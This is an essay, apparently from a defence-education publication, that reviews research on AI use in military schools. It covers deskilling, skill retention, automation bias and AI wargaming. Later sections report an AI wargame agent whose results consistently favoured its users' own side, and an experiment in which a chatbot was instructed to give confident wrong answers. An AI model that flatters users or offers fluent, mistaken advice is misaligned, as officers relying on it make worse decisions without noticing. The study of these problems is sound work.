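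Most of the loss was among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They skipped more problems and solved only 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. The answer-seekers had probably missed the practice and lost the habit of trying, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have erased the fractions they learned at school. They also had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on correct answers, whereas a logistics officer with trucks waiting would have more reason to keep trying.

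The results of a third experiment favored AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On an unaided test right afterward, students who had worked without AI averaged 56 percent, and those who had been allowed to use it averaged about 7 points more. A week later the difference was about 4 points. The students with AI had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching.

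The kind of work that AI replaces may explain these results. The Turkish pupils were supposed to learn by solving problems, but the chatbot solved them instead. Many of the undergraduates used AI to explain carbon capture, which was the subject they were meant to learn. Those who had AI do the writing kept no advantage a week later, though there were perhaps only seven of them. Better evidence comes from six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, in which researchers steered some learners away from simply collecting answers, and later test scores rose in four.

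Experience seems to help, but only within a person's own field. Contractor and Reyes also cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. According to Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the lawyers were to get a specialized tool and training in using it. The trial is probably the closest parallel to military schools, and it supports what Lacey says about colonels and what Woessner says about lieutenants.

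Professional software engineers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz than those who worked without it, and they did not finish significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). A colonel of any age who moves from tanks to space operations is in the same position as those engineers.

Students' own impressions are a poor guide to what they can do without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI help and then without it. The help improved their play while they had it but gave no reliable advantage afterward. They still rated their unaided play as more successful than players who had never had help rated theirs. The players who did gain afterward were those who had often explained their reasoning to the AI as they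 played. Lacey would have to test his students without AI to know whether it has deepened their thinking, as they believe.

### Doctors who got used to AI

Those experiments concern people who are still learning. The usual evidence that skilled professionals might lose their skills is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of their patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. These doctors had 28 years of experience on average.

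Zhou, a specialist at Stanford, listed several reasons for caution. The researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, still found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

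A Norwegian trial with a better design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before and 27.2 percent after, no meaningful change. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors showed no gain or loss.

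The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline could be temporary. If so, the doctors had lost some alertness rather than skill. That would be less of a problem for a hospital than for a headquarters, where staff have to plan well the same night their system fails.

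Evidence on never-skilling (failing to learn a skill because of reliance on AI during training) among doctors is thin, and some of it is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. Those trained with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

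### From pupils and doctors to officers

None of these people were officers. Officers at a staff college have more experience and more at stake than paid volunteers solving fractions, so they may be less likely to lose skill, but any loss would be harder to notice. A colonoscopist examines patients every week and learns from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, while a staff officer may plan one river crossing in a career and never find out whether another plan would have worked. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the effect of military education in general on officers' thinking also becomes clear only years later.

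The learning results probably apply best to cadets, who are close in age to the people in several of the experiments and do similar work. In *AI in Military Education*, Augier and Porchia apply three risks from medicine to the military: deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Mis-skilling means learning to do something wrong because the AI did it wrong. For example, a cadet might learn to estimate fuel from a model that always leaves out the return trip. The experiments above would not have detected this kind of error.

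The evidence is too mixed to justify taking AI away from colonels for most of a course. It does justify occasionally testing them without it, roughly as Woessner proposed.

### The competence line

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) asks the Army to draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks should move to machines, which people and machines should do together, and which soldiers must still be able to do without machines. Commanders would then train and assess their soldiers accordingly. Reid supports the Army's use of AI and wants soldiers who can still fight when a system is "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient".

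It is easier to identify the parts of a task that officers must be able to do without AI than to sort whole tasks this way. Suppose a captain has to estimate fuel for 40 trucks driving 150 kilometers to a depot and back. On a good road, each truck burns 60 liters per 100 kilometers.

| Part of the task | Who does it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Look up fuel use and total it for every possible route | Machine | A model compares twenty routes in seconds |
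| Adjust for hills, heat, idling and detours | Human and machine | The model lists what could raise consumption, and the captain knows that it rained all week |
| Make a rough estimate and decide how much to hold in reserve | Human | 40 × 300 × 0.6 = 7,200 liters, plus a quarter, makes 9,000 |

If the model leaves out the return trip, it will recommend 4,500 liters including the reserve, and the captain can catch the mistake with a one-minute calculation. But suppose the model gets the distance right and uses the consumption rate for a good road, when mud will raise consumption by half. The trucks will need 10,800 liters, but the model and the captain will both get 9,000 because both use 0.6. The captain's calculation will seem to confirm the model's answer, and the convoy will run out of fuel about 50 kilometers from home.

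Arithmetic therefore protects against gross errors, but the more serious mistake is in an assumption. Reid wants soldiers to understand the assumptions that AI increasingly makes for them, and for this task a captain probably learns them best by driving in mud and doing a few estimates by hand. A human should decide the size of the reserve because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept, as do the weights in the river crossing.

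If each commander decides what officers must be able to do without AI, two battalions could set different requirements, which is a problem because officers change posts every few years. A school could set a minimum for everyone, such as the rough estimate, and let units add to it.

### When the system is down

Officers can lose access to AI if an enemy jams their network or their headquarters loses power. Marine Corps University accepts this as a reason for restricting AI in class, and officers accept it more easily than any other argument for learning to work without AI.

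The argument that officers may lose access to AI applies to fewer situations than it seems to. Jamming cuts a link, but a smaller model can run on a laptop without one. A headquarters that has lost its laptops too has also lost most of its maps, messages and records, and its staff won't be carrying out all seven steps of the planning process as the manual describes them. Armies also depend on radios and trucks, and they prepare for breakdowns mainly by keeping spares, so Lacey could fairly answer that the Army should buy backups.

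Backups won't cover everything, because equipment gets destroyed and batteries run out. The argument supports practicing a short, crude version of each essential task, such as estimating fuel on paper or writing a one-page order from a paper map. It doesn't extend to having students write twenty-page strategy papers unaided, since officers don't need to produce those during a power cut.

The risk that a working AI system will be wrong justifies teaching officers to do much more without AI than the risk of jamming does. The Modern War Institute at West Point has published an argument that leaders need to master the basics of warfighting so that they can step in when AI "crashes, hallucinates, or produces flawed outputs". A crash is obvious, but to notice a flawed output, an officer has to know roughly what a good one looks like. That can require long, slow reading and writing, which the jamming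 argument leaves out.

### Calculators

Woessner compares AI to the pocket calculator. Children still learn basic math before they use one. When he taught statistics, he had students use a simple calculator and a sheet of equations to work out regressions, which fit a line to data. He found that they were better afterward at using software that did the same thing instantly.

He let his students use a calculator for multiplication, which they had mastered years before, but they still had to do the part they were there to learn. This is a sensible rule for AI as well.

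The comparison is also less helpful because a language model may choose the method, the facts and the assumptions, while a calculator correctly does only the operation its user chose. The model sometimes gets one of these wrong, so its users have more to check. But schools stopped teaching the slide rule without apparent harm, and they may be able to drop some staff skills too, such as formatting a briefing. Lacey would add most writing to that list, but writing out an argument is how many people discover that it doesn't work, and a student who sends the model a one-line prompt skips that step.

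### Judging advice in a field one never learned

Woessner also claims that students must know a subject before they can judge what AI tells them about it, which is too strong if taken literally. Commanders regularly act on the advice of doctors, lawyers and engineers without having studied medicine, law or engineering. They judge the advice by asking for reasons, getting a second opinion, and remembering who was right last time. Lacey similarly relies on AI to translate about half the sources it recommended for his new book, because they are in languages he can't read. That is reasonable for a first look, provided that someone who reads the language checks any passage the book depends on.

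Woessner gives an example that shows how hard judging a model's answers can be. ChatGPT's first answer to him was that a country must obey the Geneva Convention even when its enemy ignores it. He thought the text said otherwise and argued at length until he got an answer accepting that gross violations affect what the parties owe each other. To him, this showed how easily a model could mislead a student with less knowledge and confidence. But most international lawyers would agree with the first answer, because the conventions require respect "in all circumstances". The model may have dropped a sound answer because a confident professor, whose research is on political bias in universities, kept pushing.

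This supports Woessner's conclusion better than his own reading of it does, because only someone who knew the law could tell which of the two was right. It also suggests that officers on a staff can divide the work of checking advice. For each kind of advice that matters, at least one of them should be able to check it, and the others should know whom to ask. Training that person takes longer than a week, so a school can't wait until the need arises.

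### How often to practice

Some skills need to be learned only once. Woessner's students worked out regressions by hand to understand them and probably never did it again. But officers must keep practicing fallback skills, such as estimating fuel on paper, because these are useless if they have faded when the system fails.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the evidence on how well such skills last. Unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Airline pilots who rely on automation retain their skill at handling the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. This complicates Lacey's argument about age, because a colonel who planned without AI for twenty years may have used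 it for the last three and so lack recent practice.

Better tools can make the problem worse. Gan and Gan model an organization that uses an automated checker alongside human checkers. In one example, a better automated checker raises the share of errors caught in normal operation from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. People then add so little that the organization stops having them practice. When the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in an organization that had the worse checker and kept its people in practice. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not measurements, but a busy staff could easily behave this way. If a fuel tool has been right for two years, a commander has little reason to spend an afternoon on paper estimates.

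Planning to retrain people after a failure is a poor substitute for maintaining their skills. If skill fades by 10 percent a period and new training takes four periods to take effect, Gan and Gan calculate that the organization has to start with 37 percent more skill than its minimum. A quicker remedy is for checkers to be more suspicious while the tool is down. In their example, letting checkers raise false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent raises the share of errors caught from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, but checkers spend more time on work that was fine.

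Some American regulators require a minimum amount of practice. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. These rules don't always guarantee the right kind of practice. In 2016 government auditors found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which had been encouraging manual flying, was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

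Once a quarter is a reasonable first guess for staff officers too, but their work is very different from that of pilots and reactor operators, and a school could find a better interval by testing its graduates. It could have them check a convoy estimate containing a planted error without AI, a third of them after three months, a third after six and a third after twelve. Each officer should take the test only once, since taking it is also practice. If most officers tested at six months find the error but few tested at twelve do, the Army should schedule practice at least twice a year.

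## Do people advised by AI still decide for themselves?

An officer who can find a planted error in a fuel estimate may still not look for one when an AI tool wrote the estimate and the convoy leaves in an hour. Researchers have measured fairly well how often volunteers follow wrong advice in short tasks, and have measured it at least once in cadets, but they have hardly any measurements for officers making plans.

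### Counting mistaken trust and mistaken doubt

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that a person rejects. Suppose three captains each ask the same AI system 100 times whether a bridge will carry a tank. The system is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
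|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Adams | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 10% | 2.5% | 96 |
| Captain Brown | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 100% | 25% | 60 |
| Captain Clark | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80 |

Adams and Brown agreed with the system equally often, so they would look alike in a log of their clicks. But Adams caught 18 of the system's 20 mistakes, while Brown caught none and overruled it 20 times when it was right. Clark used no judgment and still did better than Brown. A school that only told officers like Clark to disagree with AI more often could make them perform as badly as Brown.

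Agreement between a person and the system can also make the advice seem more influential than it was. If Adams had already decided that a bridge would hold, the system's agreement didn't change that decision. The better experiments therefore record a person's answer before and after the advice. They also need to know the correct answer, which a staff planning a real operation doesn't.

Relying too much on automation and wrongly rejecting it have both killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Automated tracking and identification failed in Patriot missile batteries, and the units usually relied on the automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner after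 rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question that used a military task. They surveyed roughly a thousand adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look and parts of the aircraft hidden.

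In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, but in fact made the recommendations right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 percent, among people with a moderate background and lowest, at 16 percent, among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

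If the same is true of officers, a two-hour introduction to AI could make them more deferential than no introduction would. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time and did not train any of them. The falling part of the curve is also based on a minority of respondents, since three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

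The curve shows how often people switched, which isn't the same as over-reliance, because some switches corrected mistakes. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn found that about half of the switches by those with little AI background went from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

People who were worse at the task also switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. This fits the case for teaching officers to do the work themselves, although confidence can also make people reject good advice.

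### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they had invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

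Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public did, in 3.9 percent of these trials compared with 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so over-reliance was impossible. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the researchers estimated over-reliance at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, which is about the same ratio.

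The figures for under-reliance are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public in 45.1 percent. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. This is probably because the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers. A cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's therefore seems to count as having rejected its advice.

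It is also unclear why cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, averaging 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52 percent and guessing would have given 50. The cadets also volunteered, received a little course credit, and took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT was already familiar.

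Cadets might also be slow to change their minds about anything, since they switched about as rarely for a human analyst as for AI. But they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor, and it is sensible to treat a new system this way. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

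The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they overlook something because the advice omitted it. The second problem may be more common in planning. A major could check every figure in an AI-written plan and never notice that it leaves out what to do with prisoners.

Identifying an aircraft in a picture is also very different from running a headquarters, and some researchers are trying more realistic tasks. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for example, uses a detailed replica of an AI system that supports military targeting.

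### Taking a chatbot's answer

Unlike participants in the aircraft experiments, who received a recommendation whether they wanted one or not, chatbot users choose when to ask and get an explanation with the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this situation in three experiments with 1,372 people. They gave participants puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

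Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. After consulting it, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent when it was wrong.

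Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 80 percent figure overstates the harm. People working without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed its wrong answer would have given a wrong answer anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before they asked the chatbot. Someone who already believed that the ball cost 10 cents and then read the same answer from the chatbot received false confirmation but did not give up a sound judgment.

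Participants' accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent of puzzles right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. Compared with the group that had no chatbot, good advice raised their score by about 25 points and faulty advice lowered it by about 14. Even though the chatbot was wrong half the time, they got about 51 percent right overall, slightly more than that group. If they had kept using it in the same way, they would have matched that group with a chatbot that was right only about 36 percent of the time.

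Their confidence is more worrying. People with the chatbot were on average 77 percent confident in their answers, compared with 65 percent for people without it, and they were no less confident when more of the chatbot's answers were faulty. A falsely confident officer has no reason to ask a colleague or warn the commander, as an unsure officer might.

In the second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed faulty advice about as often as those with unlimited time, 72 percent against 75 percent. They solved fewer puzzles correctly and followed good advice less often, but there was no reliable sign that the time limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

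Money and feedback helped participants judge the advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0 percent for the others, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. A school should want this kind of improvement, because both error rates fell. But these participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Officers in the field rarely learn so quickly whether they were right, although they can in a classroom exercise.

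The participants were students and online volunteers solving puzzles with little at stake. The chatbot's error rate was artificial, and current models would rarely miss puzzles this easy. The result that probably carries over is that people often accept a fluent, confident explanation of a wrong answer, even when they could have worked out the right one.

### What officers say about trusting AI

Officers usually sound cautious about AI. Paul Lushenko, of the Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In one experiment, he had them read about randomly assigned military uses of AI and rate their trust and support from one to five. The uses varied in whether AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions, and in whether a human or a machine had oversight.

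Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers had the least trust in strategic AI under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8 percent below that of a baseline group that read about neither feature, compared with 10.5 percent below for strategic AI under human oversight. Officers most supported AI that makes battlefield decisions under machine oversight, but they trusted it less than they supported it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept it. If so, an officer's use of a tool is poor evidence that the officer thinks it is reliable.

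A separate conjoint experiment from the same month tested what would make officers trust AI used for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented systems whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, this one varied nine features. The original article, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), found that precision, a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight increased officers' trust.

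Lushenko argues that this finding contradicts earlier claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The experiment shows that senior American officers say they care about sensible things, and Lushenko cites research at Britain's joint staff college that found largely similar attitudes. But the experiment gave officers no advice to accept or reject. An officer could sincerely want human control over AI and still approve its plan after a quick skim.

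Attitudes did not predict behavior well in the West Point experiment either. The cadets were more worried than the public about AI's dangers and less likely to believe it is more accurate than people. But after the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to, neither beliefs about AI nor background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its faulty answers. One difference is that those participants had chosen to ask the AI.

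The School of Advanced Military Studies, which trains US Army planners, ran its first practical AI module in July 2025. Six students from the previous year designed the module, which had ten and a half hours of class over three days. Yandura (2025), in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, quotes students who arrived skeptical and left convinced, including a British major who now considers AI an "imperative". The school did not report testing whether the students had become better at spotting wrong answers, and ten hours of successful practice could easily make people trust AI more without improving that skill.

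Rules on AI in military education are not only American. The Portuguese Military Academy has had a standing directive on generative AI since December 2025. In *Integration Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Military Training*, Martins (2026) surveyed the academy's first-year cadets. The survey measured their perceptions of AI, not their use of it or their results. The cadets favored AI in the classroom, especially for active learning and brainstorming. Martins concluded that AI should complement teaching without weakening cadets' ability to come up with ideas, which may be hard if brainstorming is one of the main things they want it for.

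According to a comment in *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025), learning "how much trust to place in AI" is as important as having the technology. Few people at these schools would disagree, but it is hard to tell whether their students have learned how far to trust it.

### An AI adviser in the seminar room

The Army War College put an AI adviser in a seminar for 41 hours (War Room, 2024). William Barry, a professor who had developed the adviser over ten years, wrote the account with Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox. In the first lesson, Barry hid the adviser behind a laptop and quietly consulted it before speaking. Some students called this help "unfair", and in the third lesson the class demanded to see the adviser. After that, it had its own screen in the room.

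In the sixth lesson, the instructor asked the adviser for the day's three main points, wrote them on the whiteboard, and then realized that two principles were missing and one point needed clarifying. Barry and Wilcox thought this gave the class a depth of insight it could not have reached without AI, but correcting a student's summary would have had much the same effect. The instructor also knew the material best, and the account does not show whether the students would have noticed the gaps themselves.

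The adviser also took part in a wargame for 23 two-star officers. One officer asked how long a mechanized battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective. The adviser answered about six hours and suggested ways to speed up the move, and a Marine then proposed changing the plan. War Room presents this as a success. The advice influenced a senior officer, but Barry and Wilcox did not report whether anyone checked the six-hour estimate or whether the new plan was better.

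Wilcox later co-wrote a much warier article, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). It describes a war-college game from July 2025 in which one team had an AI tool on a classified network. The organizers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked the tool for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. Half an hour into play, the team realized the plan was flawed, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

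This is called anchoring, when a first suggestion pulls later judgments toward it. Wilcox and Metcalf say it delayed the team's corrections and nearly made it lose the game. They call the evidence anecdotal, and teams also stick to bad plans that their own members wrote. The college could test whether AI makes this worse by giving some teams the same flawed plan and telling them that a staff officer wrote it.

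Wilcox and Metcalf draw a broader conclusion from another exercise that month, in which Army strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. None of the students' proposals mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI tool. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to AI's inability to reason beyond familiar patterns. But the students missed Taiwan too, and the scenario didn't mention it. A simple question like "What else in the region might this affect?" might well have brought it up. The exercise is better evidence that an adviser working from the same material as the staff can miss the same things.

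A test for anchoring would also cover decisions that have no correct answer, such as the weights in the river crossing. A school could ask two groups of officers to set the weights, but first show one group an AI system's suggestion of 0.6 for speed. If that group's average weight for speed ended up closer to 0.6 than the other group's, the suggestion would have influenced them, whether or not 0.6 was a good choice.

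### Marine planners outside their specialty

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) is the most useful account of how officers choose to use AI. It describes five planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in the 2024–25 school year. In four of them, the college gave a small number of students a language-model tool. The paper, written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. The college did not judge the trial by the quality of the plans.

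Students used the tool most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and less as planning went on. Chapa and Cantu think this is because AI is most obviously useful when people are looking for new ideas. But the staff also frames the problem during mission analysis, so the students used AI most where it could most affect the plan. Students who kept using it in later steps reported better answers. They may have improved with practice, or the others may have stopped because the tool was not helping them.

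Students were also more eager to use the tool when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer said he used it much more eagerly when the exercise assigned him to plan supply or information. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs they knew well, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

The officer's preference makes sense, but it means he relied on AI most where he was least able to check it. Suppose the tool is right 90 percent of the time in both fields, and he accepts all of its correct answers. In artillery, he would be right 90 percent of the time without the tool and can catch 70 percent of its mistakes. In supply, he would be right half the time without the tool and can catch 10 percent of its mistakes.

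| | Right without AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI, unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 3 |
| Supply | 50 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 9 |

The tool helps him far more in supply, even though three times as many of its mistakes get past him there, so it would be silly to tell him to stop using it. But without it he would have known he was guessing about supply and would probably have asked someone. Now he has nine wrong answers that look as good as the rest, and if he is like the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, he is more confident in all of them.

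On a real staff, he could show the answers to a supply officer. The Marine students often turned to one another instead of the tool. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle to using AI and recommend checkpoints at which teams must bring in the tool's output. A checkpoint could also require a colleague who knows the field to review that output.

Chapa and Cantu also want planners to compare their own analysis with AI's in every phase. Planners would learn most from this in their own specialty, where the answers seemed redundant. An artillery officer who checks 50 answers about artillery will learn what the tool's mistakes look like, but he shouldn't assume that it makes them equally often in answers about supply.

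### Nine turns in a day

The Army's staff college has tried AI mainly to speed up wargames. On 12 November 2025, 32 students in two staff groups tested their plans in a wargame run with an AI agent. They completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in the usual dice-driven version, according to the U.S. Army. Each turn took about 20 minutes. Everyone had received two hours of instruction in how to write prompts and when to override the output.

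More turns help because a staff that sees a plan fail in the morning can try another before lunch. But the Army's account includes no comparison group and no measure of whether the plans improved. The Army reports that the agent revealed blind spots and factors students had not considered, but not how anyone confirmed that these were real. If the agent overestimates what artillery can do, students who play nine turns will see the same mistake nine times. With 32 students in two groups, the college could have planted an error in one group's game and counted how many students noticed.

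Another experiment at the college shows how hard it can be to remain doubtful. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), by an instructor and two students, describes a wargame in which an AI agent decided the result of each move. When the staff gave the agent detailed instructions, its results consistently favored their own side, and they often had to correct it. With simpler instructions, the results seemed more realistic to them.

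In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent left the battalion with 75 percent of its strength and the enemy with 40 percent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked the agent to explain. It pointed to the available aircraft and artillery. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support:

| Support for the battalion | Friendly strength left |
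|---|---|
| Aircraft and artillery both effective | 75% |
| Aircraft effective, artillery marginal | 65% |
| Artillery effective, aircraft marginal | 70% |
| Both marginal | 55% |

The test proved only that the agent was consistent, although the authors concluded that it "proved that the AI's initial logic was sound". Almost any model of combat, even a badly wrong one, would give the battalion heavier losses when it had less support. The authors also say that the agent correctly applied the Army's tables of weapons effects. Looking up those figures and working through the turn by hand would be a real check, but the test they describe used the same agent each time.

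The staff may have been wrong and the agent right. The agent exposed their unnoticed assumption that the support would have little effect, as a good adviser would. But Small Wars Journal also calls the human "gut check" the "ultimate arbiter of realism", and here the staff gave theirs up. They had already seen this kind of agent favor their side, so they had good reason to insist on evidence from another source.

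The college has also given AI a role above the students. In a capstone exercise in the 2025 school year, a language model acted as the higher headquarters, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). This can save instructors a lot of work. But students normally follow orders from a higher headquarters, and in this exercise the orders came from the kind of system they were supposed to question everywhere else.

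### When the adviser is nearly always right

People tend to check a system less as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate system's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

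The result depends on how much more accurate the system becomes. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| AI advice that is wrong | Wrong advice people accept | Mistakes that get through, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 18% | 60% | 108 |
| 2% | 95% | 19 |

A small improvement in the AI's accuracy can let more mistakes through if people become too lax in checking its recommendations. At least by this count, that can't happen once fewer than 80 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, because even someone who accepts all of them lets through fewer mistakes than before.

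Checking can also do harm. Suppose an AI system is right 98 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a suspicious officer overrules one in ten of its correct answers. Over 1,000 decisions, the officer introduces 98 mistakes and catches at most 20. Lushenko cites research finding that people working with AI can do worse than the better of the two would alone. For routine questions with a clear answer, deferring to a well-tested system may be the right decision.

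However, an average error rate doesn't show where the mistakes occur. A rate of 19 in 1,000 would be excellent if the errors were scattered at random among minor questions, but they may be concentrated in situations unlike the system's training data. Wilcox and Metcalf reasonably expect war to produce many such situations, and an enemy who learned what confuses the system could also create them on purpose. If each of the 19 mistakes did five times as much damage as one of the original 80, the 19 would do more harm in total.

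It therefore makes sense to defer to the system more on routine questions than on unusual or high-stakes ones. A staff could accept its road distances with an occasional spot check, but have someone independently estimate whether the enemy will counterattack. This requires officers to recognize when a situation is no longer routine, even though the system's answers may sound just as confident.

Students who use accurate AI systems also get little experience of being misled. If an AI tool is wrong 2 percent of the time and a student relies on it for ten important answers during a course, there is an 82 percent chance that all ten will be right. She could graduate without ever having a reason to doubt it. Instructors who want every student to meet a serious error will have to plant one, and then point it out to the students who missed it.

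## What can ethics training change?

Planted errors teach officers to check facts. But an officer can check every fact and still approve a strike she believes is wrong, because the system recommended it and the commander is impatient. Ethics training for work with AI aims to give officers knowledge of the rules, the habit of judging for themselves, and the courage to reject a recommendation. A school can teach the rules in an afternoon, but the habit and the courage take practice, and it is harder to tell whether a student has acquired them.

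Smith (2025) argues in *Educating the AI-Ready Warfighter* that AI's role in military education should be limited to "enhancing thought and not making decisions". Smith is an Air Force lieutenant colonel and was a finalist in an AI essay contest whose entries Air University published. He wants schools to support this rule with ethical training and with assessments of how and why students reach a decision. A student who knows the rule can still break it, because accepting a good suggestion rarely feels like letting a machine decide.

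### Practical wisdom

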